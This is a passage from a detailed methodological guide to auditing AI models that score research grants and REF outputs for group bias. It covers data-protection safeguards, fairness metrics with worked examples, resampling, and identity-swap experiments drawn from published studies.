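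The next step is a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned and how the funder will reduce them. The law requires one when a project is likely to create a high risk, and the ICO treats matching data from different sources as a warning sign. The funder can also use the assessment to decide which data the audit needs. For example, it needs each person's broad ethnic group but not their date of birth.

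The funder's existing privacy notice may cover evaluations of how inclusive its funding is, but probably not scoring by a model, so the funder then publishes an update and emails the applicants and reviewers. The 2025 Act excuses researchers from telling people about a new use of their data if doing so would take disproportionate effort. The ICO consulted on this exemption in *Research, Archiving and Statistics Provisions*. A funder with an email address for every applicant would struggle to claim the exemption, but an auditor tracing thousands of REF co-authors would have a much better case.

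No one on the project needs both the proposals and the ethnicity data. One member of staff can run the model on the text without seeing anyone's ethnicity. A second can replace the names of applicants and reviewers with codes and join the scores to the ethnic groups. The auditor then receives a table of codes, calls, scores and ethnic groups, without the text. This follows the general approach to research safeguards in Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Using personal data in research*, which is to use anonymous data where possible and coded data otherwise.

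The coded table is still personal data for the funder, which can reverse the codes. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who can't reasonably identify anyone. The auditor shouldn't rely on that ruling, because in a small field the funding call and ethnic group may be enough to identify the only Black applicant.

Published results can identify people too, even if the funder leaves out the small groups. Suppose one call had 40 applicants, one of them Black. The funder reports an average score of 4.20 for all 40 and 4.22 for the 39 others, and withholds the Black applicant's score. Anyone can work it out as 40 × 4.20 − 39 × 4.22 = 3.42. Allowing for rounding, the score is between about 3.03 and 3.82, and since it is an average of three whole numbers, it must be 3.33 or 3.67. To prevent this, the funder has to withhold a second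 figure or publish only the results for all four calls together.

If the audit finds that the model predicts unfairly low scores for Black applicants, the funder can retrain the model, restrict its use or drop it. The funder may not use the linked table to find Black applicants with low predicted scores and reconsider their applications, because the monitoring condition doesn't allow decisions about particular people. It could instead have staff re-read every application that the model scored low, since that doesn't depend on anyone's ethnicity.

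The funder should set a deletion date that leaves time for someone else to check the results. Data-protection law lets organisations keep data longer for research or statistics, as long as the safeguards stay in place.

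## Comparing the model's scores with the experts' scores, group by group

Comparing a model's score gap between groups with the experts' gap takes only simple arithmetic. But the same model can look fair on one measure and unfair on another, so an auditor has to know what each measure leaves out.

### Pass rates and false rejections

Suppose a call attracts 1,000 applications, 600 led by men and 400 by women, and the experts pass 480 of them. To make the model as strict as the experts, the auditor ranks the applications by predicted score and counts the top 480 as the model's passes. Applying the experts' pass mark to the model's scores would usually pass more than 480, because language models tend to give higher scores.

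| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 600 | 400 |
| Experts pass | 300 (50%) | 180 (45%) |
| Model passes | 330 (55%) | 150 (37.5%) |
| Both pass | 240 | 108 |
| Experts pass, model rejects | 60 | 72 |
| Experts reject, model passes | 90 | 42 |

The pass-rate gap is the men's pass rate minus the women's. It is 5 percentage points with the experts' scores and 17.5 with the model's, so the model amplifies the gap. Thirty fewer women and thirty more men pass with the model's scores than with the experts'.

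The false rejection rate is the share of the experts' passes that the model rejects. It is 60 / 300 = 20% for men and twice as high for women, at 72 / 180 = 40%.

The audit needs both measures because the pass-rate gap can stay the same while one group gets much worse decisions. Suppose the model passed 300 men and 180 women, as the experts did, but chose the women at random. The gap would still be 5 points. If the experts had also passed 240 of the 300 men the model passed, the false rejection rate would be 20% for men and about 55% for women.

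### When the model's scores are bunched together

Pass rates depend on a single cut-off, so an audit should also compare average scores, which reflect every application's score. The group gap in a set of scores is the men's average minus the women's. Raw gaps are misleading when the model's scores are bunched close together, as they were in Thelwall and colleagues' study of UKRI grants. The table combines the figures for the first EPSRC call, 4.37 (0.82) for the reviewers and 4.70 (0.29) for the best model, with invented averages for men and women.

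| | Men | Women | Gap | Gap ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' average | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Model's average | 4.73 | 4.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Average error (model minus reviewers) | +0.28 | +0.41 | | |

Relative to the spread of scores, the gap between men and women is as large under the model as under the reviewers. The raw gap is about two-thirds smaller under the model because its scores are less spread out. For the same reason, the average error (the mean of predicted score minus expert score within a group) is 0.13 points higher for women than for men, which makes the model appear to favour women.

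The simplest remedy is to divide each gap by the standard deviation of all the scores in that set, as in the last column. The figure to test is then the change in the gap:

model's gap in standard deviations − experts' gap in standard deviations

An auditor who wants average errors in the experts' units can first stretch the predictions onto the experts' scale:

rescaled prediction = experts' mean + (prediction − model's mean) × (experts' standard deviation ÷ model's standard deviation)

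A prediction of 4.99 becomes 4.37 + 0.29 × (0.82 ÷ 0.29) = 5.19. After rescaling, the average error in this example is zero for both men and women.

### Rank gain

Rescaling works best when both sets of scores have a similar shape. Ranks don't depend on shape, so they are safer with a language model. Within each call or Unit of Assessment, the auditor ranks the items once by expert score and once by predicted score, giving the lowest item rank 1 and tied items their average rank. Then, for n items,

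percentile rank = 100 × (rank − 0.5) ÷ n

rank gain = percentile rank under the model − percentile rank under the experts

In a call of 500 applications, one that the experts rank 300th from the bottom and the model ranks 350th has a rank gain of 10 percentile points. The auditor averages these gains within each group. The gains add up to zero across the whole call, so in a call with 400 women and 600 men, if the women lose an average of 3 points, the men gain an average of 2.

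Three reviewers who give whole marks from 1 to 6 can produce only 16 different averages, so many applications will tie. In a call of 524 applications, a mean of about 33 share each value. Breaking these ties by application number or surname would add meaningless differences and could create a gap between groups.

Rank gain counts movement anywhere in the ranking. If only the top 30% win funding, an applicant who rises from the 20th percentile to the 30th still isn't funded, so rank gain can't replace a check at the cut-off.

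This comparison also tends to favour whichever group the experts scored lower, because noise in the model's scores shrinks the gap between groups. If women average the 46th percentile in the experts' scores, random scores would move them to about the 50th, a gain of about four points. An auditor can estimate how much of a change comes from noise. If the model's scores are linked to sex only through the experts' scores, the model's gap in standard deviations should be roughly the experts' gap times the correlation between the two sets of scores. With a gap of 0.24 and a correlation of 0.26, that is about 0.06.

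Noise in the experts' scores raises this benchmark because it lowers the correlation without shrinking the difference between the groups' averages. If three reviewers score each application and their scores correlate with one another at 0.24, as UKRI reviewers' scores do, the benchmark rises to about 0.13. A model with a gap of 0.24 would therefore match the experts' gap but still have nearly twice the gap an auditor would expect from its accuracy.

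### Calibration by group

A model is calibrated by group if the same prediction means the same thing for each group. To test this, the auditor sorts the applications into, say, five bands by predicted score and compares the men's and women's average expert scores within each band. A regression does the same in one step:

expert score = a + b × predicted score + c × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man)

Here c is how much higher the experts marked women than men with the same prediction. If c is negative, the model rates women more generously than the experts did, and if c is positive, less generously.

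For pass or fail decisions, the equivalent figure is the share of the model's passes that the experts also passed. In the 1,000-application example, it is 240 / 330 = 72.7% for men and 108 / 150 = 72.0% for women. An auditor who checked only this figure would call the model fair, although its false rejection rate is 20% for men and 40% for women.

### Why the measures can't all be equal

Both results are correct because they divide the same overlap by different totals. In any group, the share of applicants that both the model and the experts pass can be worked out in two ways, which must agree:

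model's pass rate × agreement rate = experts' pass rate × (1 − false rejection rate)

For men this is 0.55 × 0.727 = 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40, and for women 0.375 × 0.72 = 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27. If the agreement rate and the false rejection rate are each the same for both groups, the model's pass rates must have the same ratio as the experts'. A funder that also wants the model's pass rates to be equal can achieve this only if the experts' pass rates are equal.

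The table shows what happens if the model's totals stay at 480 passes and 348 agreements with the experts but are split differently between men and women.

| Men / women | Model as it is | Equal false rejection and agreement | Equal false rejection and pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications passed | 330 / 150 | 300 / 180 | 288 / 192 |
| Pass rate | 55% / 37.5% | 50% / 45% | 48% / 48% |
| False rejection rate | 20% / 40% | 27.5% / 27.5% | 27.5% / 27.5% |
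| Agreement rate | 72.7% / 72.0% | 72.5% / 72.5% | 75.5% / 68.0% |
| Experts' rejects that the model passes | 30% / 19% | 27.5% / 22.5% | 23.5% / 28% |

In the middle column, the model's pass rates match the experts', so it reproduces their 5-point gap. It still passes a larger share of the men the experts rejected than of the women they rejected.

This arithmetic explains only small differences between groups here. When the experts' pass rates are 5 points apart, the measures in the two right-hand columns differ between men and women by at most 7.5 points, so a supplier could not use it to excuse false rejection rates of 20% and 40%. The funder should decide before the test which measure takes priority. For early rejection I would choose the false rejection rate, because a reviewer may never see an application that the model rejects.

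### Margins of error by resampling

An auditor can get a margin of error for all of these measures by bootstrapping, or resampling the data. The auditor draws 600 men at random from the 600, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor then draws 400 women in the same way, ranks the new set of 1,000, applies the cut-off again and recalculates every measure. After 2,000 repetitions, the range from the 50th lowest result to the 50th highest is a 95% confidence interval for each measure.

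Resampling must keep each application's model score and expert score together, because the two are related. If one person has several applications or outputs, the auditor should draw people rather than individual items and keep each person's items together. For a trained predictor, repeating the training on different halves of the data is also worthwhile, because the predictions depend on which items it learned from.

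In the example, the intervals come out at about these values:

| Measure | Result (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' pass-rate gap | 5 | −1 to 11 |
| Model's pass-rate gap | 17.5 | 11 to 24 |
| Change in the gap | 12.5 | 6 to 19 |
| Women's false rejection rate minus men's | 20 | 12 to 28 |

The gap in the experts' scores could be due to chance, but its increase under the model almost certainly isn't. The auditor should test the increase directly rather than check whether the first two intervals overlap, because they can overlap even when the change is real.

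Resampling fails with very small groups. If the experts passed only five disabled applicants and the model passed all five, every resample would give a false rejection rate of 0%, so the margin of error would appear to be zero. The exact confidence interval has an upper limit of about 52%.

### Indicators, citations and the REF panels' scores

The earliest large comparison of this kind appeared in *The Metric Tide* (2015), a report from the Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE). Analysts linked 149,670 outputs from REF 2014 to 15 indicators, including citation counts, measures of journal standing and numbers of tweets. They modelled the chance that an output scored 4*, then added the submitting researcher's sex and career stage to the model. This is in effect a calibration test of whether the panels scored men's and women's outputs differently when the indicators were the same.

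In four of the 36 subjects, women had significantly lower odds of a 4* than men with the same indicators. Their odds were 0.8 times men's in psychology, 0.7 times in computer science and architecture, and 0.6 times in economics. In economics, 30% of men's outputs and 18% of women's scored 4*. If a man's output has a 30% chance of a 4*, a woman's with the same indicators has about a 20% chance, so the indicators account for only a small part of the gap. HEFCE used a 1% significance level, at which 36 tests would produce fewer than one false positive on average. Early-career researchers also did worse than expected from their indicators in economics and in social work and social policy.

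A model built on these indicators alone would probably have scored women's outputs in the four subjects higher than the panels did. That could mean the panels undervalued women's work or the indicators overvalued it. HEFCE assumed that the indicators reflected quality and raised the possibility that the panels were biased against women. Alan Dix, who had sat on the computing panel, used public REF 2014 data in *Evaluating research assessment* (2016) to argue that the REF results were biased by gender, institution and area of computing.

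In *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?*, Thelwall, Levitt and colleagues report a similar result from REF 2021 data. They rescored 73,612 articles using citations alone. They ranked the articles in each Unit by citation rate, adjusted for field and year, and set the cut-offs so that each grade had the same number of articles as the panel had given it. If a panel had awarded 4* to 40% of the articles, the most cited 40% got 4*. An auditor can use the same method to turn any model's bunched scores into REF grades.

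The team then subtracted the panel's grade from the citation grade for each article and compared the average shift for men and women. Women gained more than men in 26 of the 34 Units. The confidence interval included zero in almost every Unit, so the individual results are weak evidence. But if each Unit were equally likely to favour either sex, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 8 would occur only about three times in a thousand. Grades based on the journal's citation rate also favoured women in 25 Units.

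Thelwall, Levitt and colleagues cite a comparable result from Italy, where Jappelli, Nappi and Torrini examined 7,500 outputs from the national research evaluation that had both peer-review and citation-based scores. Women's outputs scored lower than men's on both, but the difference was larger under peer review, even after adjusting for age, rank and co-authorship. Neither result proves that panels are biased, because citations measure only part of what panels judge.

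### The trained predictor of 2022

For their 2022 REF report, Thelwall and colleagues tested the predictor they had trained. They converted each grade to its share of a 4* article's funding and subtracted the panel's figure from the model's. They compared the average difference for men and women, and for early-career and experienced researchers, in the 12 Units with the most predictable scores.

When the software learned from half of the articles and predicted the rest, the team found no systematic shift for or against women or early-career researchers. The error bars on these results show the highest and lowest values from ten runs. They indicate how much the result depends on which half the software learned from, and are not a confidence interval for the gap.

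The team also tried a more cautious method called active learning. The panel scores the articles in batches of 10%, and the software picks the articles it predicts with the least confidence for the next batch. The panel stops once the software can predict the rest with 85% accuracy. Small shifts appeared within some Units. In public health, early-career researchers lost 4% relative to others. Among the Units that reached the 85% standard, the largest shift by sex was 5% in favour of men.

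Across all the articles in those Units, the shifts were only 0.3% and 0.4%, mainly because the panel would still have scored most of them. An auditor should report the shift both for all articles and for the predicted articles alone. The first shows the effect on this year's funding, and the second shows what would happen if the funder later let the model score more articles.

The predictor systematically changed institutions' results. Smaller universities gained in all eight Units where it was 65% to 72% accurate. Lower-scoring submissions also gained, and the correlation between a submission's average score and its gain was between −0.5 and −0.85 in six of the eight. Active learning weakened both patterns. Thelwall and colleagues attribute the patterns to simple error, since any mistake on a 4* article lowers its grade.

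Suppose two departments each submit 100 articles, and the panel gives 4* to 80 from the first and 20 from the second, and 3* to the rest. A model that gives the wrong one of these two grades to 30% of the articles at each grade would award 4* to 56 + 6 = 62 articles from the first department and 14 + 24 = 38 from the second. The gap falls from 60 articles to 24, although the model's error rates are the same for both departments. Citation-based grading also disadvantaged high-scoring departments in almost every Unit. Thelwall notes in *Assessing research with AI support* that assessors could compensate for this bias.

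The same drift can affect an equality audit. If a group of researchers works mostly in low-scoring departments, prediction errors alone would raise the group's average predicted score. That increase could hide a loss compared with colleagues in the same department, so the auditor should also compare groups within departments.

### ChatGPT and the 2021 articles

The August 2026 study by Kousha and Thelwall is the largest audit by sex of a language model's research scores. ChatGPT had scored 89,744 REF 2021 articles on the 1* to 4* scale from their titles and abstracts, without the authors' names. Kousha and Thelwall calculated rank gains within each Unit, using departmental averages in place of the deleted REF scores. Articles with a male first author gained more in 23 of the 34 Units. Of the 13 significant differences, 11 favoured men, and the two that favoured women were in Clinical Medicine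 and Area Studies.

If neither sex had an advantage, a split of 23 to 11 or wider would happen about 6% of the time. The 11 to 2 split among the significant results is stronger evidence, because a split at least that wide would happen about 2% of the time. The men's gains were mostly in health, science and engineering.

Single-author articles didn't show this pattern. In the arts and humanities, women gained more in nine of the ten Units, though none of the differences was significant. The social sciences showed no clear direction. Since men's papers gained mostly in fields where people work in teams, the result may depend on who is listed as first author as well as on what they wrote.

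The size of the effect is hard to judge because Kousha and Thelwall report differences in average rank from a statistical test. These differences grow with the number of papers, so they advise reading them mainly for direction. Average rank gain in percentile points would have been comparable between fields such as Classics and Engineering.

The departmental averages are a more serious problem because they hide differences between colleagues. A model that merely reproduced a panel's lower marks for women would therefore seem to favour men. This may have happened in medicine, science and engineering, where the panels scored women's outputs lower. The study gives a funder good reason to test a language model for a gap by sex, but it can't show whether ChatGPT amplified the panels' gap or copied it.

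The results for women differed across these audits. Citation-based grades favoured women slightly, the predictor fitted to the panels' own scores favoured neither sex overall, and ChatGPT mostly favoured men. A funder therefore can't rely on an audit of one kind of model to judge another. No study of REF 2021 tested the model's scores by any characteristic other than sex and career stage.

### Grant scores

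No published study seems to have compared a model's grant scores with reviewers' scores by group. Sandström and Thelwall missed the most obvious opportunity when they tested a language model on the applications that Wennerås and Wold had used to argue that reviewers undervalued women. They removed personal information from the 142 applications and did not report results by sex.

They did ask each model for a separate score for the applicant's competence, the criterion on which Wennerås and Wold had found women at a disadvantage. Someone with access to the data could compare the gender gap in a model's competence scores with the gap in the reviewers' scores. But the result would be imprecise. Even if half of the applicants were women and the model matched the reviewers as well as the best one did overall, the audit could reliably detect only a difference between the two gaps of about 0.54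 standard deviations or more.

The 2,267 UKRI applications would allow a much better test if UKRI linked the applicants' declared sex to the scores. If women led 30% of the applications, an audit of the best model could detect a change of about 0.16 standard deviations in the gap.

Trained predictors are less likely to reach this stage. Thelwall expects them to be very inaccurate on grant applications, because citations and journal citation rates are the strongest predictors of quality scores and a new proposal has neither. He thinks language models may do slightly better but may give higher scores for good writing.

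A model can introduce a gap between groups that is absent from the experts' scores. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave human-written and AI-written physics proposals similar scores, averaging about 3.5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI-written proposals an average of 4.47 and the human-written ones 3.59. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.41 and 3.47, respectively.

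Using AI to write a proposal isn't a protected characteristic, but groups of applicants may differ in how often they do it. If 60% of one group and 40% of another submitted AI-written proposals, and the model added 0.9 points to each of those proposals, the first group's average would be 0.18 points higher for that reason alone. To check for this, an auditor can ask the funder to record which applicants used AI, then compare the groups separately among those who did and those who didn't.

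## Changing the author's name or university and keeping the text the same

A model may score men's and women's applications differently because of the applicants' gender or because the two groups wrote different texts. In the identity-swap test, the auditor gives the model the same text under two author names or two universities, so any consistent difference in the scores must come from the name or university.

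Experiments on human reviewers, such as the one with the Nobel laureate's paper, also change the name and keep the text the same, but the same person can't review a paper afresh under a second name. A language model has no memory of earlier requests if each one is sent separately, so an auditor can have it score one text under forty names.

### Choosing the texts

The best texts for this test are past applications or papers from the scheme where the funder would use the model. Some should have scored near the pass mark, where a small change in score can change the decision. Howell and colleagues used ten articles that a leading journal had already published, and the simulated reviewers recommended rejection only 6.7% of the time. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter at least as much for weaker papers.

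The auditor then removes anything that identifies the real authors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, deleted acknowledgements and reference lists as well as names, because self-citations can reveal who the authors are. Grant applications need more editing. If the text mentions a laboratory in Edinburgh but the applicant is listed at a university in Bolton, the test partly measures how the model handles the contradiction.

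A model may recognise a paper even without these clues. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, correctly named who wrote six of Howell's ten papers, although the journal had published them after the model's training data ended. The training data probably included earlier drafts and press coverage. The team altered the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer name anyone. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), a model kept the true author on its list of candidates in 84% of cases, but this was an easy version of the task because the other candidates came from unrelated fields. If the model recognises the author, a false name may have less effect than it should, and a version with no name isn't anonymous. An auditor can check for this by asking the model who wrote each text before the test starts.

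### Choosing the names and universities

Each pair of identities should differ in only one attribute. For example, John Smith and Mary Smith, both at MIT, differ only in sex, but Liam Smith at MIT and Tatenda Moyo at Midlands State University in Zimbabwe differ in the prestige of their university, their country and probably the ethnicity a reader would assume.

The last two profiles come from an experiment in *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025), which compared eight highly ranked universities with eight lower-ranked ones and gave each author a name common in the university's country. The profiles are plausible, but half of the lower-ranked universities are in Vietnam, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Nigeria, and none of the highly ranked ones are, so any preference for the highly ranked universities could partly be a preference for their countries.

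Howell and colleagues avoided this by pairing universities in the same US state: Harvard with Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. A UK auditor could pair the University of Leeds with Leeds Beckett University.

An auditor who wants to measure the effect of country as well as prestige needs four universities. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, used MIT, the National Autonomous University of Mexico, Framingham State University in Massachusetts and the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. The prestige effect is the average score for the first two minus the average for the last two. The country effect is the average for the two American universities minus the average for the two Latin American ones. The models judged candidates for jobs, loans and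 grants, not papers, and each ethnic origin had only one name, so the design is more useful than the results.

With only one name per group, an auditor can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the group or from that particular name. Howell's team used 40 names from lists that earlier researchers had validated, and combined each with all four universities. Names also signal class and nationality. Rupert and Wayne are both British men's names, but readers may assume different backgrounds. A famous name brings a reputation with it, and an invented university tests how the model treats an unfamiliar university rather than a low-status one.

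Language models seem to associate names with whole career histories. When Howell's team asked another OpenAI model to write CVs for the same 40 names, it gave tenure to 55% of the men and 31% of the women in the CVs.

### Repeating the runs

The auditor scores every text twice under the same name to measure how often decisions change by chance. If 10% of decisions change with the same name and 12% change with a different one, most of the changes are noise. Noise moves decisions in both directions about equally, so the auditor measures bias by how much more often one name gains than the other.

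Running the model more times on each text reduces the noise for that text, but it doesn't replace testing more texts. Howell and colleagues scored each of their ten papers 50 times under every combination of name and university. They did this for five separate tasks, such as an editor's score and a reviewer's recommendation, and collected more than 400,000 responses. This gives a very precise estimate for those ten papers but little information about how the effect varies from one paper to the next. With a budget of 20,000 runs and two names, 1,000 texts with ten runs per name would usually be better than 100 texts with 100 runs per name.

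The auditor should also use the exact model version and instructions that the funder plans to use, because small changes to either can change the result.

### Comparing the pairs

Suppose an auditor scores each of 500 papers under both name A and name B, averages several runs for each version and applies the same pass mark to both.

| | Pass under B | Fail under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass under A | 200 | 40 | 240 |
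| Fail under A | 22 | 238 | 260 |
| Total | 222 | 278 | 500 |

Name A has a pass rate of 48% and name B 44.4%, so the net shift is (40 − 22) / 500 = 3.6 percentage points. The 438 papers with the same result under both names say nothing about which name did better. If the names made no difference, the other 62 should split about evenly, 31 each way. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

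(40 − 22)² ÷ (40 + 22) = 324 ÷ 62 ≈ 5.2

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and one as high as 5.2 about 2% of the time. The model therefore probably favours name A, but the size of the shift is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 6.7 points.

The 48% and 44.4% come from the same 500 papers. If an auditor treated them as separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points either way, and the shift would look like chance. Comparing each paper with its own altered version halves the margin because it removes the differences in quality between papers.

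For scores, the auditor subtracts one version's score from the other's for each paper and averages the differences. If the average is 0.05 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, the margin of error with 500 papers is about 0.03. If scores were as bunched as the best model's in the first EPSRC call, half of the applicants had each kind of name, and 30% of all applicants passed, a shift of 0.05 would lead to pass rates of about 33% for one group and 27% for the other.

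### Reading the probabilities behind the score

Whole-number scores can hide a small effect. A language model writes by giving every possible next word or symbol a probability and then choosing one. When it writes the score, it might give "3" a probability of 90% and "4" a probability of 10% with one author name, and 82% and 18% with another. The stated score will usually be 3 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 3.10 and 3.18.

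Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, describe how to extract these figures. They told ChatGPT to give only a score, then collected the five most likely symbols at that point and kept the valid scores. If 4\* has a probability of 0.3, and 3\* and 2\* have 0.1 each, dividing each by their total of 0.5 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The weighted score is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.4. Scores calculated this way followed the REF's departmental averages slightly better than ordinary ChatGPT scores.

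Asking the model to state the percentages itself is no substitute, because in medicine and the life sciences it gave the same list (10%, 20%, 40% and 30%) in more than half of its answers, regardless of the article.

Auditors also need to repeat runs when they use probabilities. Thelwall and Yang asked ChatGPT the same question about one article five times, and the probability of a 4\* was 10%, 18%, 8%, 18% and 8%. The difference between 3.10 and 3.18 in the example could therefore arise without any change of name. Some companies don't release the probabilities, but an auditor can read them from a model that runs on the funder's own computers, as UKRI's test models did.

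### Nine models and sixteen universities

Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared stated scores with probabilities in the widest of these experiments. They took 252 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, half of them accepted, and asked nine models to review each paper with a single author's name and university attached. They compared every version from a stronger university with every version from a weaker one.

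The table shows how often each side got the higher score for the accepted papers. It covers four of the seven models whose probabilities the team could read, and one model whose probabilities it could not.

| Model | Stated score: stronger / weaker / tie | Probabilities: stronger / weaker / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% / 1.5% / 94.2% | 68.6% / 26.6% / 4.8% |
| Mistral Small | 14.0% / 5.5% / 80.5% | 65.3% / 29.8% / 4.9% |
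| QwQ 32B | 22.7% / 9.8% / 67.5% | 49.8% / 29.6% / 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% / 1.1% / 97.2% | 56.8% / 27.7% / 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% / 7.4% / 67.4% | not available |

All nine models favoured the stronger universities. The gaps were much wider in the probabilities, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that the developers' later training masks a bias in the models without removing it.

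Rounding could explain most of this without any masking. Whole-number scores turn small differences into ties, and the probabilities break those ties. With ties excluded, Ministral 8B favoured the stronger university in 74% of comparisons by stated score and 72% by probabilities. The preference was slightly weaker in the probabilities in 12 of 14 cases (seven models, with accepted and rejected papers counted separately). The probabilities are better at detecting small effects, but an auditor who uses them should report the average difference in points, because a count of wins treats a difference of 0.01 the same as a whole point and can make a tiny effect look large.

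The author's sex had smaller effects, and their direction depended on the model. For accepted papers from MIT, Gemini gave the male name the higher stated score in 14.7% of comparisons and the female name in 12.5%, while QwQ favoured the female name by 18.0% to 12.2%. Every model also favoured an author with 100 publications in top venues over one with none, and most favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate.

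These differences changed some decisions. Gemini accepted 17% of the papers it had rejected with no author named when a stronger university was added, and 10% when a weaker one was added. Of the papers it had accepted with no author named, it rejected 10% with the stronger university and 17% with the weaker one. Some of these changes in both directions must be noise.

### Simulated editors and famous economists

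Howell and colleagues found a much smaller effect. GPT-4o mini's scores for papers from the less prestigious universities were 1.0% lower when it acted as an editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as a reviewer. As a reviewer, it also recommended rejecting them 0.5 percentage points more often. Showing any author's identity reduced rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points compared with anonymous papers.

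Sex and race changed the scores by 0.3% or less. But the gap between women and men in rejection recommendations was 1.6 points less favourable to women at less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. This result survived Holm's correction, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni's that compares the strongest result with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on. An apparent penalty for Black authors at the prestigious universities looked significant on its own, with a 2.7% probability of arising by chance, but it was one of 40 tests and did not survive the correction.

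In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave 330 economics papers to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each paper appeared once without an author, once under each of six universities and once under each of 20 names, for 27 versions per paper and 8,910 in total. Ten of the names belonged to leading economists, five men and five women, and ten were random. The models rated each version for a top economics journal, from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is).

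GPT-4o mini scored the same papers 0.39 points higher under the famous men's names than without a name. That is about two-thirds of the standard deviation of its scores in the team's main sample of papers. Gemma and Llama also gave higher scores to papers under famous economists' names, and all four models gave higher scores to papers attributed to MIT and Harvard. Gemma gave lower scores to papers attributed to universities in Singapore, Thailand or South Africa.

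Three of the models scored papers lower under the famous women's names than under the famous men's names. This may reflect sex, but the five women may also be less famous than the five men. Reputation seems the more likely explanation because random female names did not lower scores in a similar way. Tests for sex bias should therefore use unknown names. The team scored each version only once, so it could average out the noise across papers but not measure it.

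All three teams found that GPT-4o mini favoured prestigious universities. They used different scales, papers and universities, so their results don't give a single figure for the size of this preference.

### A null result and some newer models

Alharbi found no effect of author identity on review scores. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 papers from ICLR 2026 three times each: once with no author named, once with authors from highly ranked universities and once with authors from invented universities. In that order, Qwen's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38, and Pixtral's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08.

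The papers themselves barely affected the scores either. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. When the models had only the text, their averages for every group of papers fell between 7.0 and 7.2. The 0.06 difference between strong and weak universities is small, but so is the difference between the models' scores for good and bad papers. A null result is convincing only if the scores vary enough for a bias to show. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had the same problem in *Need or Reputation?*, which tested whether models playing a professor would share articles and data with researchers from poorer countries. In a pilot, every model approved every request. When the models had to choose between two people, three large commercial models favoured researchers from the Global South, and two small open ones favoured those from the Global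 North.

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model saw the titles and abstracts of ten computing papers and picked the best one for a research question. The researchers then swapped the journals, citation counts, author records and universities between prominent and obscure papers. GPT-5.4 changed its choice in 22% of cases, Claude in 25% and Gemini in 27%, compared with 33% to 63% for five small open models.

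The team did not repeat the unchanged version, so some of those changes are noise. A change also doesn't necessarily show a preference. When the team inflated the record of a middling paper, GPT-5.4 and Claude picked it slightly less often than chance. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that newer models ignore prestige, and the developers have since released newer ones.

A mild instruction to ignore prestige made the three commercial models change their choices more often, by 3.9 points on average, while a stronger one that told models to judge only the abstract reduced the changes. Across all eight models, the stronger instruction cut mentions of prestige in the written explanations from 32% to 8%, but the share of choices that changed fell only from 44% to 31%. An auditor who read only the explanations would greatly overestimate the instruction's effect.

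### What the swap can't detect

The test measures only the effect of giving a model the author's name or university. An auditor can't use it to judge a model that isn't given either, and such a model can still have an indirect gap, as ChatGPT seemed to in Kousha and Thelwall's study.

The three main experiments put one author on each paper, but many real papers have a long list. An unfamiliar name probably matters less among ten names than it does alone, so an effect found with one author may not apply to a consortium. If an application will name six investigators, the auditor should swap them one at a time and then swap the whole team.

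A swap can show that the model responds to prestige, but not whether it responds more strongly than the reviewers it would assist. Testing that would require human reviewers to judge the same papers under the same names. Howell and colleagues point out that they had no such reviewers.

### The equivalent for a trained predictor

A trained predictor such as the 2022 REF model doesn't take names as input, so the equivalent test changes the features that describe the authors and keeps the article's own citations, journal and abstract the same.

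Suppose an auditor has 400 articles by early-career researchers. The auditor matches each one with an article by an experienced researcher in the same Unit of Assessment, with similar citations and a similar journal, and copies that author's track record into the early-career researcher's row. The auditor then runs the fitted model on the altered rows without retraining it. If 24 articles rise to a predicted 4\* and 6 drop below it, the net shift is 18 / 400 = 4.5 percentage points. McNemar's statistic is 18² / 30 = 10.8, which is strong evidence that the track record itself raises the model's predicted scores.

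Once trained, this kind of model always gives the same prediction for the same numbers, so the auditor needs to run each test only once per model. The auditor should still repeat the test with models trained on different halves of the data.

Copying a real colleague's record is safer than inventing one. A model built from decision trees will produce a prediction for any combination of numbers, but if few or no training articles resemble that combination, the prediction means little. The auditor should change the features together as well as separately. Track record, team size and journal standing tend to rise together, so the prediction may barely change when only the track record does, because team size already carries much of the same information.

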